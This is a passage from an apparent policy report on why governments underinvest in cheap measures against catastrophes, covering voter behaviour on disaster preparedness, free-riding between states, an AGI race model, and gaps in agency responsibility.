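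The apparent conflict between the 1978 result and Wiener may arise because the rare causes in that study included tornadoes and botulism, which make the news when they kill. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people take excessive precautions when an example of a risk comes readily to mind, and too few when none does. On this view, Wiener's mechanism should apply to an engineered pandemic but not to a plane crash.

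Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev tested a similar idea in 2004 by offering people a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. About two thirds of those who read the probabilities took the certain loss, compared with less than a third of those who had to learn the odds by sampling outcomes. People typically sampled each option about seven times, which leaves a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Most people get even less information about real catastrophes, because they never see one.

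Inattention can affect cost-benefit analysis. Posner valued each life lost in a very unlikely catastrophe at $50,000, assuming that people would pay almost nothing to avoid such a risk. At that value, a person would pay 5 cents to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, compared with $14.20 at the current American value of a statistical life. Wiener notes in his review that Posner recognised that economic theory doesn't support the lower figure, since the value of avoiding a death barely changes as a small risk gets smaller. Posner used the low figure to show that precautions are worth their cost even then, and Wiener thought this understated the case for them. Agencies that use their standard value therefore keep the public's inattention out of their results.

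The evidence that people become numb to large death tolls is mixed. In 1997, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, so people implicitly valued each life less than a tenth as much in the larger disaster. But they may have been judging what share of the problem the institute would solve. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to one named girl as to a cause described with statistics about millions of people. When Maier and colleagues repeated that experiment with nearly 1,000 people in 2023, the difference disappeared.

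If numbing were complete, concern wouldn't grow with the death toll, and a larger disaster would feel just as bad as a smaller one. Suppose one disaster would kill 1,000 times as many people as another but is 100 times less likely. Its expected death toll is ten times as high, so it deserves ten times as much attention. But if the two feel equally bad and people allow for the probabilities, the larger disaster will get only a hundredth as much attention as the smaller one.

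Misjudging danger may not explain what voters want from governments. Friedman (2019), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks. Their ranking of the risks by number of deaths correlated closely with the true one (0.82), but it explained little about which risks they wanted the government to reduce. Their views about which victims deserve protection and about the government's responsibilities explained more. Publicising the size of a risk may therefore change fewer minds than advocates expect.

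### When nobody would be left to pay

Wiener's third mechanism doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. A $10 million measure that removed the risk would be well worth it for society but not for the shareholders.

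Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016) argue that institutions, individuals and governments can all have rational incentives to treat unpredictable risks as smaller than they are. They suggest compulsory liability insurance as one correction. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* applies similar reasoning to AI developers. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible and exceed what any plausible insurance policy would cover.

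Politicians face a similar limit on what they can lose. Voters can at most end a politician's career, whether a disaster kills a thousand people or a billion. They usually can't do that if the disaster comes twenty years after the politician failed to prepare for it.

### Focusing events and fading attention

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. In January 2005, experts were calling the weak levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, even though most of the spending would protect other areas.

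Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, show how briefly public concern about disaster protection may last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because the first survey let people choose two priorities and the second only one.

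Gallagher found in 2014 that the number of American flood insurance policies rose by about 9% after a flood, then took about nine years to return to its earlier level. In places that hadn't flooded but received the same television stations as flooded areas, the increase was about a third as large, which suggests that people respond to news of floods as well as to direct experience.

Nine years can still be too short for a big project. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government set out to improve the city's levees by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina struck before the work was finished. A measure like DNA screening has an advantage because a legislature can pass a screening law while people are still paying attention.

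A focusing event may also produce the wrong rule. Schauer and Zeckhauser warn that officials increasingly write rules in response to notorious cases, which are often unusual. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to heavy spending on airport security, which Healy and Malhotra suggest may have been excessive. The public's reaction is harder to fault. Many people drove instead of flying after the attacks, although past statistics showed that driving was far more dangerous. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that reasonable people could believe at the time that those statistics no longer applied.

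### Votes for relief and for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra mainly wanted to know whether voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. They studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using data on the 3,141 American counties and equivalent areas, except those in Alaska, which doesn't report results by county. For each county, they added up federal disaster spending over the three years before each election. They divided this spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

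Healy and Malhotra tested whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that had received more money than usual. A simple comparison of counties would be misleading, because a county in Florida differs from one in Vermont in much more than its hurricanes. Their analysis therefore included county effects, which remove lasting differences between places, and year effects, which remove national swings such as those after a recession. They also controlled for storm damage and the party's previous vote share.

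When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Relief brought in about one additional vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. The estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the margin of error rules out an effect more than about a sixth as strong as that of relief.

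Federal spending matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For each dollar of damage, relief rose from 11 cents before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 one. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief than others, but not significantly more preparedness money. Relief doesn't always win votes, however. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Katrina, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections, perhaps because voters remembered the chaotic first days.

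### How $1 of preparedness came to be worth $15

The low spending on preparedness would be harmless if preparedness achieved little. Healy and Malhotra estimated its value in four steps:

1. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles rose by 1%, damage to property and crops in the following cycle fell by 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so 0.105% of it is $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
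3. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage avoided in one cycle for each extra dollar.
4. The protection continues in later cycles. Healy and Malhotra assumed that it wears out by 6% a year and discounted the savings at 4%, so each cycle's saving is worth about two thirds of the one before. Together the savings come to about $15.

The $15 figure is imprecise. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone puts the return anywhere from about $3 to $27. Preparedness money also doesn't go to counties at random, which could bias the estimate. And $15 is an average, so the next project may return less, as Ord objected about Shulman and Thornley's programme. However, the estimate leaves out any lives saved, and even a $3 return would justify more spending than the government chose.

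### Why voters might ignore preparedness

Healy and Malhotra considered five explanations for the difference and tested four of them, some only in part.

| Explanation | Reason to reward relief but not preparedness | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefits | Relief often goes straight to individuals, while preparedness mostly protects whole communities | Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but not relief to communities |
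| Visibility | Voters and journalists notice relief more | Even large preparedness projects won no votes; no data on news coverage |
| Credit | A project may prove its worth under a later president | Projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either |
| Unseen alternative | Nobody sees the damage that a project prevented | No test |
| Shortsightedness | Relief helps at once, preparedness later | Spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three years |

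The results favour the explanation based on collective benefits, but only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so these data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went to them personally. The test of shortsightedness shows only that voters remember relief from two years ago. They could still care little about floods ten years ahead.

Election results show what voters rewarded, which may differ from what they wanted. The results therefore don't fully support Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters are interested only in relief after a disaster.

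### Surveys that point the other way

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, and registered their main predictions in advance. They explained that relief comes after a disaster and prevention before it, then asked which the government should put first. In 2021, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

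People often endorse worthy causes in surveys, so Gilens and colleagues looked for signs that support for prevention was shallow. Before raising prevention themselves, they asked respondents to write down their thoughts about disaster spending, and 30% mentioned prevention unprompted, while 33% mentioned relief. Later they showed respondents nine arguments for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first. Support for prevention fell slightly when people also read the case for relief, but support for relief fell about as much when they read the case for prevention.

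They then described governors running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, or had refused to. Extra spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as extra relief spending. It raised the share of people who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

Referendum results offer some evidence that voters value disaster prevention and not only relief. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 that state legislatures had put on the ballot solely to pay for disaster prevention. Voters passed nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on general-election ballots over a similar period. The difference means little, since one more defeat would have cut the rate to 73%. Some of the votes also followed a disaster,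 which may have raised support. But if voters cared only about relief, prevention measures should have done clearly worse than others.

An earlier survey found more divided opinions. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to split $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. They set out to explain why voters resist long-term investment, while Gilens and colleagues interpreted the 48% as support for it. The federal government was spending about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness, so the median respondent wanted preparedness to get roughly 15 times its actual share.

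The same survey described a dam that would cost $2 million and save $20 million in each flood. With a flood every ten years, the dam would save an average of $2 million a year, yet more than 30% of respondents opposed it or were undecided. People who described themselves as patient were more likely to support it, but people who had lived through a disaster were not, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured that experience by respondents' own accounts or by damage records for their county.

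That last result doesn't fit well with the idea that people neglect catastrophes because they lack experience of them. Katrina influenced voters hundreds of miles away, but living through a disaster seems to teach people little about whether preparation works. Telling them about its benefits is more effective. When Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that more preparation could have cut Katrina's cost from $100 billion to $7 billion, they gave about $5 million more of the budget to preparedness, an increase of 12%.

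### Voters who never hear about it

The election results and the surveys can be consistent if voters favour prevention but rarely learn who provided it. Suppose that hearing about a flood project would persuade one voter in ten to support the president, but only one in 500 hears about it. The president gains 0.02 percentage points, too little for Healy and Malhotra to detect. By contrast, Gilens and colleagues told every survey respondent what the governor had done. In a referendum, the measure is printed on the ballot, so voters don't need to know who was responsible for it.

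Voters understandably stay uninformed about prevention. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains almost nothing by studying federal grants for levees. Journalists also get a better story from a rescue than from a flood that was prevented.

Legislators may also misread their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022), told people how much their state spent on disasters and how much damage it had suffered. On average, people wanted their state to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief. State legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief, and gave more weight to support for relief than to support for preparedness. A politician who thinks voters don't care about prevention has no reason to advertise it. Voters then don't hear about it and don't reward it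 at the next election, which seems to confirm the politician's belief.

This account is plausible but incomplete. Survey respondents don't have to pay the tax, and people who hear about a real project may still not change their vote. A direct test would be to tell randomly chosen voters what their own representative had done about prevention, then see how they voted. The closest evidence comes from Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the president's party was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. The communities may have differed in other ways, so Healy and Malhotra call the result only suggestive.

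### From floods to unprecedented catastrophes

Floods and fires happen often enough for voters to see governments provide relief, and voters can reward politicians for that instead of for prevention. After an event that killed 5 billion people, there might be no relief, election or government, so the finding that relief wins votes explains little about why governments neglect global catastrophes. The finding that preparedness wins no votes is more relevant, because whatever stops voters from noticing a new levee would also stop them from noticing a rule about DNA orders.

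The survey findings apply less well to AI. Gilens and colleagues asked about natural and public health disasters, which are familiar. Support for preventing floods doesn't show that people would pay to prevent something that has never happened. Polls on AI rules that don't mention a cost also don't show that people would pay for them.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness, but did not clearly punish it either. The lack of clear punishment may be the most important result for cheap measures, because a legislator who votes for a $10 million programme probably loses nothing at the next election. Voters' indifference can therefore explain why nobody hurries to propose such a programme, but not why anyone would block it. It also means a few interested people can decide the matter, as one House committee did with asteroids.

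### What might help

If the main problem is that voters and legislators lack information, publicity should help. Mullin and Hansen (2022) told randomly chosen local officials about newspaper coverage of an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs, even though these required a large tax increase. Advocates could also show legislators polls of their own constituents, which costs far less than changing public opinion.

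Advocates can draft a bill before the next focusing event, as NASA did with its plan for the asteroid search. A bill drafted in a quiet period can cover a whole class of dangers, not just the one that has just made the news. Once it passes, fixed budgets and required progress reports can keep the work going after attention fades. *Fast and Slow Thinking in the Face of Catastrophic Risk* recommends such laws and institutions because feelings are a poor guide to large losses.

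Better information wouldn't fix weak deterrence, because it doesn't change what a company or politician stands to lose. Compulsory insurance could make companies pay for some of the risk in advance, although no insurer could cover the largest losses. Regulators could also penalise near misses, but that would give companies a reason to hide them.

Wiener warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. An attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit Earth. Officials need time to look for such side effects, but have very little when they write a law in the weeks after a disaster.

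## Concentrated costs, shared benefits and rivalry between states

When most voters ignore a cheap measure, whether it is adopted depends on the few people who follow the issue. If those people would have to pay for it, they may defeat it even though the measure would benefit society far more than it would cost.

### Who pays and who gains

The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule costs five companies $10 million a year, or $2 million each, and is worth $142 million a year to 330 million people, or 43 cents each. If a $1 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 60 percentage points, one company would gain $1.2 million on average in the first year alone, so it has reason to pay for the campaign even if the other four contribute nothing. To match that budget, 2.3 million supporters would each have to give up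 their whole gain for the year.

Few of the people who benefit from protection against catastrophe will contribute to a campaign for it, because each of them gets the protection whether or not they contribute. Olson argued that large groups usually overcome this free-riding only by forcing members to pay, as a state does with taxes, or by offering them something outsiders can't have, such as a trade union's legal help. His theory is too pessimistic in one respect, since a single rich donor can pay for a campaign that millions of people who each benefit a little would never fund. Much of the advocacy for protection against catastrophes depends on such donors.

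The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. The examples in the last column are from the measures described earlier, not from Wilson.

| Who pays | Who gains | What Wilson expected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | The payers resist, and the policy needs a skilled campaigner to rouse the public | Solar storm rules for utilities |
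| Many | A few | The beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone objects | Asteroid search, as a source of money for observatories |
| A few | A few | Two organised sides fight or bargain | DNA screening, where suppliers that screen want to bind rivals that don't |
| Many | Many | The outcome depends on what most people think | Sewage testing |

The table helps explain the asteroid search, which cost each American only a few cents a year, too little for anyone to organise against. The other cases fit less well, since utilities became subject to a rule they had resisted, and DNA suppliers still don't have the rule they want. Concentrated costs make a measure harder to pass, but they can't explain why it fails if nobody who would bear them opposes it.

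When a measure costs only money, a government can remove the motive to oppose it by paying the cost. The $10 million would come to 3 cents per American. But companies may also object to losing freedom, which official cost estimates leave out. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies invest too little in planning for failures that their safeguards don't prevent, partly because a firm commitment limits their freedom. A promise to stop a model's release at a certain warning sign takes little time to write but could be very expensive to keep when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

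Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file their planned responses to particular emergencies. Companies with good plans could earn access to public computing resources or government contracts, so those who bear the cost would also get a benefit of their own.

### What a single country gains

Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. A state can tax its citizens to pay for national public goods such as defence, but no world government can tax states to pay for global ones, so each state can leave the spending to others.

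Shulman and Thornley valued a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the decade's risk of catastrophe at $646 billion for the United States. The same cut is worth far less to a country of 5 million people that values a life at $5 million:

- Each resident's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points, which saves 2,750 lives on average.
- At $5 million each, those lives are worth $13.75 billion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves about $7 billion.

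The country would lose heavily if it paid for the $400 billion programme alone. At least 58 countries like it would have to split the cost equally for each to gain more than it paid.

A government that counts only its own citizens' lives can therefore reject a measure whose benefits to the world far exceed its cost. If every life has the same value, Americans receive about 4% of the benefit of a measure that protects everyone equally. A US government that counts only this share should pay for the measure only if the world gains more than $25 for each dollar spent. For the country of 5 million, the threshold is over $1,600.

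Cheap measures against the largest catastrophes can be worth their cost even to a single country. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, a $10 million measure is worth its cost to Americans alone if it cuts the decade's risk by 1 in 65 million. It would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 700,000 to be worth its cost to the country of 5 million alone. Free-riding can explain why small countries do little, but it is a poor explanation for why the United States would refuse such a measure.

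A large country might still wait in the hope that another will pay. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, Anomaly (2009) expects leaders to wait even when acting alone would benefit their own country. For a cheap measure, though, waiting is usually the worse choice. Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and is worth $142 million a year to the country. Paying brings a net gain of $132 million, so waiting a year is better only if the chance that another country pays is above 93%. If the measure is worth just $12 million a year, a 17% chance is enough to make waiting better.

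Climate policy offers some evidence that small countries leave more of the work to others. *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World* finds that larger nations pledged more for the Paris climate conference, relative to both their income and their past emissions. But cutting emissions is expensive, so the pattern may be weaker for measures that cost a few million dollars.

### Best effort, total effort and weakest link

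How much free-riding matters also depends on how countries' efforts combine. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett distinguishes public goods that need only the single best effort, those that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, and those that are limited by the weakest effort.

One successful effort is enough to deflect an asteroid. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* considers a case in which astronomers find a huge asteroid due to hit Earth in 25 years, and concludes that one country would gain by deflecting it alone. That seems right once people know the asteroid is coming. Before then, a government has to multiply the benefit by the very small probability of an impact, and none has kept a deflection spacecraft ready. The United States has nevertheless paid for most of the search for dangerous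 asteroids.

A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so the damage depends on the world's total emissions. Each country gains a little from its own cuts and more from everyone else's. If one country's rules raise costs, polluting industries may also move abroad, which would cancel part of the cut.

Disease eradication depends on the weakest link, since one country where the disease persists can reinfect the others. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same group. He expects governments to spend too little on preventing an attack, which could start in any country, and more on measures that limit the damage at home, such as vaccine stockpiles. The American record fits this, since the government stockpiled smallpox vaccine after 2001 but still doesn't require every DNA supplier to screen orders.

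Disease surveillance mixes two of these types. Each new monitoring site improves the chance of catching an outbreak early, so the total matters. But an outbreak can begin where nobody is testing, or where the government hides it, as China did with SARS. At the time, the international rules required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments have since strengthened the rules, but a duty to report doesn't help a country that has no laboratory to identify the disease. A rich country can protect itself by paying for laboratories in a poorer one.

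AI is harder to classify. Safety research may need only one successful effort, if the discoverer publishes the result. If each AI developer adds a separate risk, the benefit of restraint depends on the total across developers. For example, if five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping one removes about a fifth of the danger. But if the danger comes from a system that any of them could build, restraint depends on the weakest link, because the fifth developer can still build it after the other four stop. The fifth may also have more reason to continue once its rivals have stopped.

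### A race that danger does not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this worry into a mathematical model, first published in December 2025. Two states, which Tan likens to the United States and China, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. Once one state deploys it, the race is over. The payoffs are:

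- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Here *V* is the value of AGI, *S* is the follower's share of it, and *π* is the chance that the AGI is safe. If the AGI is unsafe, each state loses *D*. The leader also pays the development cost *I*.

Each state compares its payoff from deploying first with its payoff from following. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

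For example, suppose AGI is worth $4 trillion, development costs $1 trillion, the chance of safety is 80%, and the follower gets nothing.

| Loss to each state in a catastrophe | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion | −$1.8 trillion | −$4 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| $200 trillion | −$37.8 trillion | −$40 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

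Both states would be better off if neither deployed AGI, but each would rather lead than follow. If a catastrophe would cause a $20 trillion loss, the states start racing once AGI is worth $1.25 trillion, even though the leader can expect to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than $6.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

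A state has more reason to race if it believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with only 70%, leading also cuts the expected loss by a tenth of *D*, so the worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason the state has to hurry. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to hold back, though few governments are likely to think that.

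The most doubtful assumption is that waiting doesn't change the risk of catastrophe. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy at the same moment, with the same chance that the AGI is safe. But one state's delay might lead the other to delay too, and Tan's formula for *π* makes AGI safer the longer developers spend on safety research.

The cancellation disappears if the rival might also wait. Suppose that when one state holds back, the other deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. Holding back is then better if *q* is below 45% in the example with a $20 trillion loss, or below about 95% with a $200 trillion loss. A worse catastrophe therefore gives each state more reason to wait. Tan's result holds exactly only when each government is certain that its rival will go ahead.

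Tan contrasts this model with a 2025 RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that restraint between two states can be stable once the cost of losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their game describes states deciding whether to start a race, while in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating. The disagreement is therefore largely about what governments believe their rivals will do, and outside checks on AI development could change those beliefs. Tan expects such checks to calm the race while both states are far from AGI. Near the end of the race, they might have the opposite effect, because a state that learns it is about to lose could rush out an unsafe system.

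Tan also suggests two ways to change the payoffs. One is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the $20 trillion example, a share of about 44% would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together. The other is a deposit that the leader loses if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. Because the leader pays before any harm occurs, this partly avoids Wiener's problem that a catastrophe may leave nobody to punish. The full deposit would be twice *D*, or $40 trillion, which Tan accepts nobody could pay, but a smaller deposit would still make racing less attractive.

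Any agreement would be easier if governments knew how much capability is too much. Barrett (2013) showed that treaties can easily coordinate countries against climate catastrophe if the countries know the exact threshold for triggering it and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. Mengesha cites experiments in which people stopped contributing enough to prevent a shared disaster when they didn't know the threshold. Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI. It helps that few states are close to the frontier, because Barrett finds that small groups can threaten more credibly than large ones to punish a member that breaks an agreement.

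The race model has little bearing on measures that don't slow anyone down. A reporting rule that costs $10 million is trivial beside a prize worth trillions, so a racing state has no reason to refuse it over its cost. It might refuse if the rule delayed a deployment by several months or revealed the state's progress to a rival.

### Leigh's account of underinvestment

Andrew Leigh, the Australian minister who cited Jones's estimate, described rivalry as one of several causes in the same lecture, published by the Australian Treasury in May 2026. Leigh treats the risk of extinction as a balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Governments can restrain the capability or strengthen the defences, but whoever pays for either receives only part of the benefit.

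Leigh gives five reasons why societies therefore spend too little:

- Future people would gain most from survival, but they can't vote, buy insurance or pay anyone to protect them.
- Countries can free-ride on one another's spending.
- Companies and states profit from new capabilities, while much of the benefit of safeguards goes to their rivals and to later generations.
- Nobody can measure the risks well, and officials may underestimate them.
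- Voters notice a rescue more readily than a disaster that never happened.

Future people's inability to vote is the weakest explanation for neglect as defined here, because it can't explain why a government rejects a measure that is already worthwhile for present voters. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

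The difference between the rewards for capability and for safety is more useful, because it applies within a single country and doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. A company can charge customers for a more capable AI model. If it finds a way to make every company's models safer, its competitors can copy the method without paying. Some safety work does help sales, since customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files. If the theory is right, companies will spend least on preventing harm that would fall mainly on people who aren't customers.

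Leigh also suggests that a country of Australia's size can specialise in an area such as biosecurity or AI evaluation and share the results through the international network of AI safety institutes. This is a sensible answer to the small-country problem, because a few million dollars of good research can help countries that could never agree on a joint budget.

### How states cooperated on ozone and smallpox

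In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agreement came to cover nearly 100 chemicals. Protection depended on countries' total emissions, so free-riding should have been a serious problem. But the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive as membership grew. A 1990 amendment also provided payments to developing countries for the extra cost of compliance.

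Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which set limits for only 38 rich countries and gave them little reason to comply. Anomaly considers this explanation incomplete because it doesn't account for why governments wrote such different treaties. Companies could replace CFCs fairly cheaply, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive and threatened powerful energy firms. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the danger was easy to explain, since a thinner ozone layer meant more skin cancer, and that influential states stood to benefit enough to justify acting even alone. The low cost probably made the strong treaty possible. This is encouraging for cheap measures, because a government that would gain by acting alone has less reason to worry about free-riders.

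The eradication of smallpox was cheaper still. In 1967 the disease killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts the savings from eradication at $1.35 billion a year, worth $45 billion in total at a discount rate of 3%. Dividing that total by the $98 million of international aid gives a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1. Countries with smallpox also spent $200 million of their own, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. Including their spending lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1, or 65 to 1 at a discount rate of 7%.

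Eradication also avoided the worst incentive problem. Once every other country was free of smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to eliminate it, because then it too could stop vaccinating. Some poor countries couldn't afford to eliminate the disease, so rich ones had to help. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year. Discounted at 3%, those savings are worth $5 billion, around 17 times what all countries together spent on eradication.

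Yet governments gave very little beyond their compulsory contributions. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) concludes that theory gave no reason to expect free-riding here, but the programme had trouble raising money and very nearly failed. This is strong evidence against treating free-riding as the main cause of neglect, because governments hesitated to pay a small bill even though a single country would have gained by paying all of it.

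*Rethinking malaria* recounts that the programme survived partly because both the United States and the Soviet Union backed it. Soviet leaders saw a chance to gain influence abroad, so rivalry gave them a reason to help. Cooperation did not end the rivalry, however. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later revealed that it had produced smallpox virus as a weapon.

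## Why no agency is responsible

The smallpox programme was short of money, but the World Health Organization ran it and could ask governments to pay. Many measures against catastrophe have no agency in charge of them. Nobody has the job of working out whether they are worth buying, so they can go unused without anyone deciding against them.

### Where a proposal stops

Most binding federal rules begin inside an agency, which drafts them under powers granted by Congress and sends the important ones, with a cost-benefit analysis, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review. Anyone who wants a rule requiring every American DNA supplier to screen its orders therefore has to start by finding an agency to draft it.

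The Department of Health and Human Services published the 2010 voluntary guidance and can set conditions on its own grants, but it has no general power over the trade in research DNA. A separate federal programme registers laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, but few DNA orders contain anything on its list. The Department of Commerce controls some exports of genetic material, but not sales within the United States. Each can truthfully say that the general problem is outside its powers. So nobody drafts a rule, OIRA receives nothing to review, and no official has to calculate whether screening is worth its cost. RAND Europe produced its detailed estimate for the EU because a philanthropic funder paid for it.

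Courts rarely force an agency to act. Anyone can petition an agency for a rule, but Livermore points out that judges defer heavily to an agency that refuses. A challenger also can't win a case by showing that the agency should have worked on a different problem with larger benefits.

Livermore concludes that the main obstacle is procedural. He thinks better methods, such as for valuing harms far in the future, would help, but that existing ones would already justify steps against almost every kind of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's figures support him on cheap measures, which can pass a cost-benefit test even with the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate. Changing those inputs alters how a proposal scores, but it doesn't lead any agency to consider one.

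The argument fails if agencies look for new things to regulate. The economist William Niskanen thought they did, because agency heads want larger budgets and more power. In that case agencies would propose every rule they could, and OIRA would only need to stop the bad ones. Livermore replies that an agency head's pay doesn't rise with the budget, that expansion brings hostile hearings, and that some heads want their agency to shrink. He accepts that a president's programme or a scandal can push agencies into action, but he expects little such pressure over catastrophes, partly because most of the people at risk live abroad or aren't born yet.

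Livermore describes the process persuasively but doesn't count the measures lost this way. Phillips-Robins (2022) reported in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that no public regulatory analysis had tried to value pandemic mitigation, controls on hostile AI or the prevention of bioterrorism. Livermore's account predicts this gap, but the gap would also exist if agencies had considered such measures informally and found none they thought worth proposing.

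### Too many agencies, or none

The legal scholar William Buzbee applied the tragedy of the commons to government agencies in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). Buzbee argued that when many authorities could deal with a problem, they tend to do too little, because whichever one acts bears the expense and controversy while the others share the credit. Citizens who want action don't know which one to press. Urban sprawl is one of Buzbee's examples, since towns, states and federal agencies all influence it and each can blame the rest.

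A model called the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that solving a problem is worth *v* to each of *n* agencies, and that any one of them could solve it alone at a cost of *c*. If they all reason alike and none knows what the others will do, the chance that nobody acts is

(*c* ÷ *v*)^(*n* ÷ (*n* − 1)).

When the solution is worth twice its cost, a single responsible agency would certainly act. The chance that no agency acts is 25% with two agencies and 42% with five. Real agencies can talk to each other, though, and a president can make one of them responsible. Failing to do so is harder to excuse because it would cost almost nothing.

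Overlapping authority also has advantages, because if one authority won't act, another may, as California legislators tried to do with their own DNA screening bill. Buzbee's account fits pandemics better than it fits bioengineering or advanced AI. Livermore describes American authority over pandemics as split among many agencies and levels of government. He wrote in 2022 that it was hard to identify even a default agency that ought to start thinking about the risks of bioengineering and advanced AI. Coordination can solve the problem of split authority, but it can't create a legal power that no agency has.

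### Two proposals to make agencies look

Livermore's remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review. The president would order every agency to list the catastrophic risks within its field, and OIRA would lead a group that compared possible responses by their costs and benefits. The group could recommend new rules, research funding or legislation. Livermore's draft order would give the group 300 days to report, after taking public comments. Regular reviews would follow once it had cleared the backlog.

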